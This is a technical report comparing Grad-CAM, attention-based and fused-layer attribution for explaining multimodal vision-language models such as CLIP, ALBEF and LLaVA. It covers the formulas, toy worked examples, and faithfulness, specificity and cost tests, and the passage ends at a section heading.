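# Vision-Encoder Grad-CAM, Attention Maps and Fused-Layer Attribution: Explaining Multimodal Models Compared on Faithfulness, Specificity and Cost

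## Multimodal models and the three places to read an explanation

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes in more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Such models caption photographs, retrieve pictures that match a phrase and answer written questions about an image. Their output alone does not show which part of the image they relied on. Researchers therefore compute heatmaps, which assign an importance value to each small square of the image and display the values as colours over it. Three common methods are Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) on the vision encoder, attribution from attention weights, and attribution at layers where image and text have already mixed. These methods differ in their formulas and in where inside the model they take their values.

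The multimodal models in this report are neural networks, which process numbers describing the input through a series of arithmetic stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with stored constants, called parameters, and passes the results on. Training adjusts the parameters over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The intermediate results are called activations and are mostly vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. All three explanation methods run the model on one image and one piece of text and work with the activations, without changing the trained parameters.

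In a toy example, an image has four patches, which show a dog, a cat, grass and sky. A model answers "brown" to "What colour is the dog?" and "black" to "What colour is the cat?" A heatmap for this image gives each patch a number, and most people would expect the dog patch to have the highest value for the first question and the cat patch for the second. Giving the dog patch the highest value would be misleading if the model had learned from its training text that dogs are usually brown and answered "brown" while barely using that patch.

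### From image to patch tokens

The model's vision encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, the kind of encoder that most of the models below use. It cuts the image into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, so an image of $H \times W$ pixels yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches. With 16-pixel squares, a 384 × 384 image gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. Each patch starts as 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The encoder multiplies these values by a trained matrix to get the patch token, then adds a trained vector, the position embedding, which depends only on the patch's place in the sequence. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch, and its final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

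The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built, and in every layer each token can receive information from all the others. After a single layer, the token at the dog's position may already hold information about the cat. By the last layer, "the dog token" just means the token that started at the dog's position, and its contents may no longer concern only the dog. Any heatmap that maps values from deep tokens back onto the original squares is accurate only if each token still represents the square where it started, which is often roughly true.

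Older encoders are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image and also end in a grid of vectors. Grad-CAM was developed for these networks, but it works with either kind of encoder because it requires only a grid of vectors from them.

### Attention weights, target scores and gradients

Attention is the operation by which tokens exchange information, and the word has nothing to do with attention in people. From each token the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, each with its own trained matrix. To update a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of the available tokens by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. A function called softmax turns these comparison scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and these are the attention weights. The result is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With queries, keys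 and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

A weight of 0.7 from the word "dog" to the dog patch means that the layer multiplies that patch's value vector by 0.7 before adding it in. How much this affects the answer also depends on the value vector and on what the later layers do. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head produces its own attention map. The smallest Vision Transformer has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so it produces 144 maps for one image.

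*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), a systematic review of explanation methods for attention-based models, describes the two variants of attention that matter here. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, so words, for example, can draw on information from image patches.

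Attention weights are available as soon as the model has run. The other two ingredients depend on the target score, the single number that the person making the heatmap chooses to explain. It may be a class score, an image-text matching score, or the log-probability of a generated word. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) write the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the image, the instruction and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so one can explain a single word such as "brown" or add up the terms to explain a full sentence.

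Some papers use the word's logit, the raw score that softmax converts into a probability, instead of its log-probability. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) does this for large vision-language models. The choice can affect the attribution. If a patch raises the logits of "brown" and "black" equally, it counts as evidence for "brown" under the logit. Under the log-probability, the higher "black" logit counts against "brown" and offsets some of that evidence.

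A gradient is the rate at which the target score changes when one of the numbers inside the model changes slightly. If the gradient for an activation is 2, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. If the gradient is negative, the score falls. Backpropagation, an algorithm also used in training, computes these rates for all the activations and attention weights in one backward pass from the score to the input. Gradients describe only the effects of small changes, so they may not predict what happens when the dog patch is removed altogether. They are useful for explanation because they are specific to a target. Changing the target from "brown" to "black" changes the gradients, but not the attention weights that the model computed before producing either word.

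### Where image and text meet in three designs

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) presented CLIP, a **dual encoder** that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. An image encoder turns the picture into one vector, and a text encoder turns the caption into another. The model scales both vectors to length 1 and takes their cosine similarity, which is high when they point the same way. Training on a batch of $N$ pairs raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. CLIP does not answer questions, so in the toy case two captions, "a brown dog" and "a black cat", replace the two questions, and the similarity is the target score.

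A dual encoder brings image and text together only in that last comparison, after each has been reduced to a single vector and no patches remain. It therefore has no fused layer, so fused-layer attribution is unavailable. Vision-encoder Grad-CAM works because the gradient of the similarity flows back into the image encoder and depends on the caption. In the Vision Transformer version, the image vector comes from the class token alone, so the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the score. Grad-CAM must instead use an earlier point, where the patches still feed the class token. Attention-based attribution can use the image encoder's self-attention, but those weights are the same for the dog caption and the cat caption because the image encoder never receives the text.

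**The encoder followed by cross-attention.** *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, a model from Salesforce Research that also starts with separate encoders, 12 layers for the image and 6 for the text. It then adds a multimodal encoder of 6 fused layers, in each of which the text tokens draw on the patch tokens through cross-attention. These layers contain a row of weights over the patches for each text token, so the word "dog" has its own four weights in the toy case.

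ALBEF has two match scores that can serve as targets. The contrastive score $s_{\text{itc}}$ compares the outputs of the separate encoders, much as CLIP does. The matching score $s_{\text{itm}}$ is computed from the output of the multimodal encoder, so its gradient passes through the fused layers before reaching the image. For question answering, Li and colleagues add a 6-layer decoder that generates the answer, and the target can be the log-probability of an answer such as "brown". All three methods can be used with ALBEF, but a fused-layer heatmap for $s_{\text{itc}}$ would be meaningless because that score does not depend on the fused layers.

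In a large vision-language model, the language model combines the image with the text. In LLaVA, built by Liu and colleagues, CLIP's image encoder produces the patch tokens, and a trained matrix converts them into vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The converted tokens and the words of the question then form one sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this arrangement as a minimal template. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that the successor, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images of 336 × 336 pixels in 14-pixel patches, which comes to 576 patches. Liu and colleagues experimented with patch tokens from before and after the encoder's last layer. Anyone applying Grad-CAM needs to know which a given model uses, because if the tokens are taken before the last layer, that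 layer doesn't affect the answer and receives no gradient.

Qwen2.5-VL, from Alibaba, has the same basic design but is more complex. Its encoder also uses 14-pixel patches, but the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a step that merges each group of four neighbouring patch vectors into one before passing them to the language model. An image of 448 × 448 pixels has 1,024 patches in the encoder and 256 image tokens in the language model, so a heatmap from the language model has a quarter as many cells as one from the encoder. If the toy image's four patches were literally 14-pixel squares, they would merge into a single token, so they are best thought of as four tokens after merging. Only 4 of the encoder's 32 layers let every patch exchange information with every other. The rest confine attention to windows of at most 8 by 8 patches, so their attention maps cannot show links between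 distant parts of a large image.

After merging, the image tokens enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", in the words of *A failure of Imagination* (2026). These language models are causal, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Shen writes the sequence as image tokens, then prompt tokens, then generated tokens. In that order, the question tokens can attend to the image tokens, but the image tokens contain no information from the question at any layer. Image and text information therefore mix at the positions of the question and the answer. Liu and colleagues randomized the order of image and question when they trained LLaVA, and when the question comes first, the image tokens do take in information from it. In either order, the language model's layers count as fused layers because they contain vectors and attention weights that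 combine image and text.

Some models separate the encoder and language model less cleanly. In InstructBLIP, a module called a Q-former sits between the two. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) notes that this module attends to the prompt as well as the image, so fusion begins before the language model. Qwen3-VL feeds visual tokens from several layers of the encoder into several layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In that model, a Grad-CAM reading at the encoder's last layer covers only one of the routes by which the image reaches the answer.

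### Where the boundaries lie

The same heatmap can go by several names in the literature. Li and colleagues use "Grad-CAM" for ALBEF's cross-attention weights combined with gradients. Kibria and colleagues classify Grad-CAM as a gradient-based method and put mixtures of attention and gradients in a separate class, "attention-centric composite methods". Shen discusses one such mixture, by Chefer and colleagues, under propagation. A reader who compares results by name alone will sometimes compare different methods.

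When choosing a method, it is more useful to ask whether it uses gradients and whether text has already entered the layer it reads. Raw cross-attention counts as attention-based attribution even when it comes from a fused layer. It depends on the question, because the queries come from the text, but it has no link to the target score. When the model is about to produce "brown", the weights are the same whether one wants to explain "brown" or the rejected alternative "black". Attention rollout is also attention-based, since it multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers without using gradients. Multiplying a fused layer's attention weights by gradients gives fused-layer attribution, as does applying Grad-CAM to a fused layer's activations.

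| Design | Vision-encoder Grad-CAM | Attention-based attribution | Fused-layer attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder (CLIP) | Image encoder, with the image-text similarity as target | Self-attention in the image encoder | Unavailable: no fused layer |
| Encoder plus cross-attention (ALBEF) | Image encoder, with either match score or an answer's log-probability as target | Self-attention in the image encoder, or raw cross-attention in the multimodal encoder | Multimodal encoder: cross-attention times gradients, or activations with gradients |
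| Large vision-language model (LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL) | Vision encoder, with a gradient that runs back through the whole language model | Self-attention in the vision encoder, or raw attention from text tokens to image tokens in the language model | Language model: attention times gradients, or activations with gradients |

One of ALBEF's own heatmaps does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. For $s_{\text{itc}}$, Li and colleagues combine gradients with the self-attention maps in the last layer of the image encoder. This is closest to vision-encoder Grad-CAM, so this report treats it as a variant that uses attention weights instead of activations. Its use of gradients excludes it from attention-based attribution, and it is not fused-layer attribution because the image encoder receives no text. Their heatmap for $s_{\text{itm}}$ is fused-layer attribution, since it comes from the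 cross-attention of the third multimodal layer, which they describe as specialised in grounding (tying words to image regions). Li and colleagues call both heatmaps Grad-CAM.

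## What faithfulness, specificity and implementation cost mean

Different methods, and different layers within one method, often produce different heatmaps for the same image and question. Choosing among them requires a standard other than how convincing the heatmaps look. Faithfulness, specificity and implementation cost are three such standards. Researchers measure the first two in several ways, which do not always agree.

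### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it matches what a person would point to, whether or not the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models and complained that many authors conflate the two.

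Suppose a model is shown a cow on grass and answers "yes" to "Is there a cow in this picture?" An expert would draw a box around the cow, but the model has learned in training that cows and grass go together, and it would still answer "yes" if someone painted out the cow and left the pasture. A faithful heatmap for this answer therefore highlights the grass. A heatmap that highlights the cow instead is plausible, but a user who trusts it will not expect the model to fail on a cow on a beach. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) mentions the grass cue and also gives the example of a car on a road. If the road led the model to answer "car", scoring the heatmap against a box around the car counts the correct explanation as an error. Real models can also be right without depending on the expected evidence. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*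 (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found many correct answers that failed its checks for dependence on the region experts had marked.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether a heatmap is faithful, since they would not need the heatmap if they already knew how the model worked. Comparing the heatmap with regions that people have marked in advance doesn't solve the problem, because those regions show what the model ought to use. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanations doesn't solve it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could tell from the highlights when to trust the model, even though the highlighted words played no part in its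 outputs.

They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information, and a determined search can always find an input on which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

For a heatmap, faithfulness involves direction as well as size. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (a different group from the one that built LLaVA), require that large values mark the parts that matter most and that the sign show whether a part raises or lowers the score. To check the sign, they take the part $x^*$ with the largest value, remove it from the input $x$, and compute

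$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y},$$

where $f(x)_{\hat y}$ is the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$. If the heatmap gives $x^*$ a positive value but $\Delta C$ is negative, removing the supposed evidence has made the model more confident, and the heatmap has the direction wrong.

### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test extends this idea to the whole heatmap. The tester removes patches from most to least important according to the heatmap and records the target score after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall early. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the test in this form and summarised the result as the area under the curve of the score against the fraction of the image removed. For $N$ patches and scores $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, joining the points with straight lines gives

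$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2},$$

and a smaller area is better.

For the four-patch image from the previous section, the question is "What colour is the dog?" and the target score is the probability of "brown". Heatmap A ranks the dog patch first, and heatmap B ranks the sky patch first.

| Order of removal | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
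| Heatmap A: dog, cat, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Heatmap B: sky, grass, dog, cat | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6125 |

For heatmap A, the four averages are 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.275. For heatmap B, they are 0.875, 0.825, 0.55 and 0.2, and their mean is 0.6125. Heatmap A has the lower score, so it is more faithful by this test. The test doesn't require anyone to decide where the model should look. If the model had relied on the sky, heatmap B would have scored better. Both rows end at 0.1 because the model still receives the question after the whole image is removed, and "brown" is a reasonable guess for a dog.

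The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred image and adds patches from most to least important, so a larger area is better. If both tests use the same grey squares for missing patches, most of the scores in the table still apply. Suppose also that the dog patch alone scores 0.7 and everything except the cat scores 0.85. Heatmap A then produces 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, with an area of 0.7125, and heatmap B produces 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.85 and 0.9, with an area of 0.4125.

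The two tests agree here, but they can disagree. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion favours spread-out heatmaps, which bring in secondary evidence early, while sharper heatmaps tend to do better on deletion. If a paper reports only one score, a method may therefore do well because of how sharp or spread out its heatmaps are.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes two related measures from language processing that don't require the full curve. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted part is removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted part remains, and despite its name, it should be small. In the example, a heatmap that highlights only the dog patch has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

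All these tests work best when the parts of the image contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind heatmaps in general, but do not endorse it. If a photograph shows two brown dogs and either is enough for the answer "brown", removing one leaves the score almost unchanged, and the score drops only when both are gone. The deletion curve would then start flat even for a reasonable heatmap.

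### Masked images and realistic edits

A more common objection is that images with grey squares in them are unlike any the model was trained on. When the score falls, the cause may be the loss of the dog or the presence of an odd grey square. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the first region added to a blank canvas happens to be oval, a classifier may label the result a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which avoids such sharp edges. For deletion, they still filled the removed regions with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

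*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because deletion begins at the real image and stays near it for the first steps. That reasoning is fair for the early steps, but by the halfway point half the image is missing, and the later scores still count towards the area under the curve.

Another response is to remove inputs in several ways. Liu and colleagues (2022) averaged their results over dropping tokens from the sequence, setting the attention to them to zero, and replacing them with a blank (a zero vector for an image region). Averaging makes the result depend less on any one procedure, although none of the three produces a natural input. In a large vision-language model, it also matters where the input is removed. Covering the dog's pixels keeps the dog out of the vision encoder, whereas dropping the dog's patch token after the encoder removes less, because other tokens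 may already have taken in information about the dog.

One can also train a new model on inputs with the highlighted parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Ambsdorf describes this procedure, known as remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It takes a lot of compute for a large model, and it tests a new model instead of the original. If the retrained model does well, the remaining data held enough information for the task, but the original model may still have relied on the removed parts.

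Realistic edits more directly address the objection that a grey square could itself change the answer. Xiong and colleagues used RadEdit, an image-editing model for chest X-rays, to remove the visible disease from the region that experts had marked, then asked the model being tested the same question again. If the answer flips, the model depended on that region. As a control, they repainted the area outside the region and required the answer to stay the same, which excludes models that react to any edit.

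This is the best reply where it is available, but it requires an image editor that can change one region convincingly. Xiong and colleagues chose chest X-rays because no other type of medical image had both such an editor and expert annotations publicly available. An editor can also introduce unintended changes that viewers overlook but that affect the model's output.

Masks are still useful if the tester adds a control. On a subset of their questions, Xiong and colleagues blacked out the region their attribution method had selected, and the mean probability of the original answer was 0.22. When they blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere, the mean probability was 0.57. Both images contained an unnatural black box, so most of the difference must come from what the boxes covered.

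### The parameter-randomization check

Deletion tests need many runs of the model. Another check takes less compute, but it tests only whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones and recomputed the heatmap. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot explain what the trained network learned.

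They illustrated the idea with a simple linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient with respect to the input is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the parameters changes the explanation. For deep networks, they randomized the layers cumulatively from the output to the input and, in a separate experiment, one layer at a time. They compared the heatmaps from before and after randomization using several similarity measures, including rank correlation, which is near 1 when two heatmaps rank the pixels in nearly the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

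Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed however much of the network was random. The heatmaps still looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without a trained model.

Whether a method passes the randomization test can depend on how similarity is measured. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. With this method, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation stayed fairly high when they ignored the signs of the values, but fell to about zero almost at once when they kept them. Grad-CAM also does poorly on one measure, an index of structural similarity,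 where its curve for a large image classifier lay near the top, close to that of Guided Backpropagation.

The choice of images also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on composite images containing several objects, using models that had learned to name only one of them. On these tasks, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. A method's failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly due to the photographs. Such a failure is still a good reason to distrust the method for debugging, as Adebayo and colleagues argue, but it doesn't prove that the method fails everywhere.

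Passing the randomization test shows even less, because a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a method could use the model's parameters to seed a random-number generator and paint the resulting numbers over the image. Its heatmaps would change completely when the parameters changed, so it would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations after randomization for a new transformer design and takes them to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The correlations show only that the heatmaps depend on the parameters. A deletion test can check whether the regions matter to the output.

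Randomizing a large vision-language model's layers from the output downwards reaches the vision encoder only after the whole language model has been randomized. The encoder's raw attention maps do not change until then, because the encoder computes them before the language model runs. Grad-CAM on the encoder can change from the first step, because its gradients pass through the randomized layers. Any report of a "pass" on such a model should therefore state which layers the testers randomized.

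### Specificity and the question-swap test

Specificity is how much a heatmap changes, as it should, when the class, question or word being explained changes. A direct test is to keep the image fixed, change the question and compare the two heatmaps. In the toy image, suppose the heatmap values for the dog, cat, grass and sky are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for "What colour is the dog?" and 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 for "What colour is the cat?" The Pearson correlation between these heatmaps is −1/3. A method that returned the same heatmap for both questions would have a correlation of 1 and no specificity.

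Changing the question usually changes the answer too, so the test can't separate their effects on the heatmap. To isolate the effect of the answer, one can keep the question about the dog fixed and compare the heatmaps for "brown" and the rejected answer "black". A method may respond to the wording of the question and still give the same heatmap for both answers, as raw cross-attention does.

Petsiuk and colleagues show that changing a heatmap's target class can reveal an ordinary classifier's mistakes, giving two examples that a single heatmap for the whole image would have concealed. For a photograph of several sheep, which the model labelled partly as "sheep" and partly as "cow", the heatmap for "sheep" fell on the white animals and the heatmap for "cow" on a black one. In a photograph of two birds, the evidence for "person" came mostly from the bird on the left.

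A low correlation between the heatmaps for two questions is not enough to show specificity. Random heatmaps also differ from one question to the next, so the differences have to reflect changes in which patches the model uses. One way to check this is to swap the heatmaps in a deletion test. Removing patches in the order of the dog heatmap should lower the score for the dog question faster than removing them in the order of the cat heatmap, and the reverse should hold for the cat question. It also helps to include a pair of questions whose heatmaps should differ little, such as "What colour is the dog?" and "Which colour does the dog have?" If a model ignores the question and uses the same patches for both answers, a faithful method will give similar heatmaps, and the lack of specificity is in the model.

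### Spatial precision and overlap scores

Spatial precision, the share of the highlighted area that lies on the relevant region, is easy to confuse with specificity. A method that draws the same tight outline around the dog whether the question is about the dog or the cat has high spatial precision on the dog question but no specificity. A method that highlights the left half of the picture for the dog and the right half for the cat is specific but imprecise.

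The simplest measure of location is the pointing game. It counts a hit if the highest point of the heatmap lies inside the box that people have drawn around the object, and the score is the share of attempts that are hits. The rest of the heatmap doesn't affect the score, and large boxes make hits easy. In the images used by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so randomly chosen points would score about 0.6. They therefore add an energy-based version, which divides the sum of the heatmap's values inside the object's exact outline by the sum over the whole image. The dog heatmap above scores 0.7 on this measure. A uniform heatmap scores the share of the image that the object fills, which averaged 0.18 in their data.

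Other scores compare regions. Let $H$ be the highlighted region, after a threshold has turned the heatmap into a yes-or-no mask, and $R$ the reference region. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H\cap R|}{|H\cup R|},\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|H\cap R|}{|H|},\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H\cap R|}{|R|},$$

where the bars stand for area. IoU, or intersection over union, is the usual overlap score. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the regions do not touch.

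A heatmap with no information in it can still get a respectable IoU. Suppose the true region fills 39% of the image and a method draws a box around the entire image, whatever the question. The intersection is 39% of the image and the union is all of it, so the IoU is 0.39, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 39%. A method that highlights a third of the true region and nothing outside it has a precision of 100% but an IoU of only 0.33, so it ranks below the whole-image box. This can happen in practice. On one dataset in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, the existing method with the highest IoU, 39.24%, had a precision of 39.25% and a recall of 99.90%, which means the highlighted region contained nearly all of the true one and a good deal else.

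A heatmap's overlap with a human-drawn region measures plausibility. The overlap is evidence of faithfulness only if someone has verified that the model's answer depends on that region, as Xiong and colleagues did with their edits. Even then, the model may also use evidence outside the region, and a heatmap that correctly highlights that evidence will score lower on precision.

### The parts of implementation cost

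Implementation cost depends first on how much access to the model a method needs. RISE, the black-box method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs only the model's inputs and output scores, because it covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes. Attention-based attribution needs the attention weights, and both gradient methods need activations or attention weights plus the ability to run backpropagation. A company that offers a model only through a web service normally doesn't provide activations, attention weights or backpropagation. Xiong and colleagues restricted their comparison to open models for this reason.

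Implementation cost also includes writing code. Nishankar and colleagues took Grad-CAM and the other gradient methods from public software libraries but had to write hooks for the attention methods. A hook is a small function that copies a layer's output while the model runs. Hooks depend on how a model organises its layers, so code written for one model may need changes to work on another. Attention rollout worked on only one of the seven transformers in their comparison, because it takes its result from a class token, which the other six lacked.

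Tuning means choosing the layer, sometimes the attention head, and the threshold that turns a heatmap into a region. Nishankar and colleagues used a standard layer for each model without searching for a better one. Xiong and colleagues chose the best layer or head for each model using 144 questions they had set aside, all of which needed marked regions. For single attention heads, choosing the threshold separately for each model raised the average IoU in their tests from 14% to 25% without changing the heatmaps. Comparing a tuned method with an untuned one is therefore unfair, and this is seldom clear from the final table.

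The time per heatmap depends mainly on how many times the model runs. The run that generates the answer already produces the raw attention weights. Gradient methods add a backward pass for each target score, so explaining a 50-word answer word by word takes at least 50 backward passes. RISE needs one run for each masked copy of the image, and Xiong and colleagues used 64 copies.

Memory is a separate limit, because a fast method may still not fit on the available hardware. In ordinary use, a model can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Backpropagation requires them again, so a gradient method must either keep or recompute them. Attention maps also take up memory, in proportion to the square of the number of tokens. With 16-pixel patches, the 12-layer Vision Transformer from the previous section has 577 tokens for a 384 × 384 image, including the class token.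 Keeping its 144 attention maps means storing 144 × 577², or about 48 million, numbers, which take up 96 megabytes per image at two bytes each.

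## Grad-CAM on the vision encoder

Vision-encoder Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from the activations at one layer of the encoder and the gradient of the target score with respect to them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed the method for convolutional networks in *Grad-CAM*, generalising class activation mapping (CAM). Both methods work with channels. The encoder produces a grid of vectors, and a channel is the set of values at the same index in every vector, which forms a small map of where some feature occurs.

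CAM requires a classifier that averages each channel over all positions and computes the class scores directly from those averages. The learned weight connecting a channel to a class then serves as that channel's weight in the heatmap. Using CAM on a network with a different design requires rebuilding and retraining the network. Grad-CAM computes the weights from the gradient instead, so it works without retraining. On networks that CAM can handle, the two methods give the same weights up to a constant factor.

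### The formula and a worked example

Let $A^k_i$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $i$, $Z$ the number of positions and $y$ the target score. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over positions to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels at each position:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_i}, \qquad L_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_i\right).$$

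ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to keep only the features that raise the score, because negative values probably belong to other objects. Without this step, their heatmaps sometimes covered more than the intended object. They used the last convolutional layer, where the channels respond to whole objects or their parts but each channel's values are still arranged in a grid. The grid was often 14 by 14 for the classifiers of the time, and they stretched the heatmap to the size of the image.

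Suppose the encoder has two channels, one that responds mainly to the dog in the toy image and one that responds mainly to the cat. All the numbers are invented.

| | Dog | Cat | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dog question, weights (0.5, −0.3): weighted sum | 0.47 | −0.17 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Dog question: heatmap | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
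| Cat question, weights (−0.2, 0.6): weighted sum | −0.14 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Cat question: heatmap | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Text ignored, weights (0.4, 0.4): heatmap for either question | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 |

For the dog question, the value at the dog patch is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.47. The activations in the first two rows are the same for both questions because this encoder never receives the text. The heatmaps differ only because the gradient gives the channels different weights. If the target score doesn't depend on the text, the weights are also the same, and Grad-CAM correctly returns the same heatmap for both questions.

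Averaging the gradient over the patches discards how it varied between them. Suppose the gradient for channel 1 is 1.4 at the dog patch and 0.2 at each of the other three. Its average is 0.5, the same as if it were 0.5 at every patch. The gradient therefore sets only the weight of each channel, and the locations in the heatmap come entirely from the activations. Two patches with identical activation vectors always get identical heatmap values. In a photograph of two similar brown dogs, the heatmap for a question about the left one may highlight both, even if the model used only the left one.

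ReLU also hides evidence against the answer, such as the −0.17 at the cat patch. Rescaling the heatmap for display hides its overall strength. Nishankar and colleagues stretch every heatmap to run from 0 to 1. If the weights for the dog question were a hundred times smaller, the rescaled heatmap would look the same. A model that relies little on the image when it answers "brown" could therefore produce a bright spot on the dog from a very weak gradient. Recording the values before rescaling makes such cases easier to notice.

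Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied their coarse heatmap by a Guided Backpropagation map to show fine detail, such as the stripes of a tiger cat. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's parameters, so the stripes in the combined image may reflect edges in the photograph more than anything the network learned.

### Caption scores and generated words

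Selvaraju and colleagues allowed the target to be any differentiable number the network computes, including the score of a caption word or of an answer to a question. They applied Grad-CAM to captioning and question-answering models as well as classifiers. How the text influences the heatmap depends on the target.

CLIP's similarity score is the simpler case. Let $t$ be the caption's vector and $v$ the image's vector, both scaled to length 1, so that the score is $\sum_d t_d v_d$. The weight of channel $k$ is then

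$$\alpha_k = \sum_d t_d\, G_{dk}, \qquad G_{dk} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial v_d}{\partial A^k_i}.$$

The numbers $G_{dk}$ depend only on the image. Replacing the caption "a brown dog" with "a black cat" changes only $t$ in the formula. Captions with similar vectors therefore get similar weights and, before ReLU, similar heatmaps.

In a large vision-language model, the route from the encoder to the target score is longer. If $H$ stands for the patch tokens that leave the encoder and $w$ for the generated word, the gradient is a product of two factors:

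$$\frac{\partial \log p(w)}{\partial A} = \left(\frac{\partial H}{\partial A}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \log p(w)}{\partial H}.$$

The first factor, the vision encoder's activations, depends only on the image. The second, the gradient, comes from a backward pass through the whole language model and the step that converts the patch tokens into its input. The gradient depends on the image, the question, the words generated so far and the word being explained, so Grad-CAM can give different heatmaps for "brown" and "black" even when the question is the same.

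The averaging step can remove much of this specificity. If a language model finds the right dog by giving one patch token a high attention weight, the gradient will tend to be large at that patch and small elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient across patches into a single number per channel. The question can still change how the channels are weighted, but the heatmap loses the gradient's information about where the relevant patch is.

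### The adaptation to vision transformers

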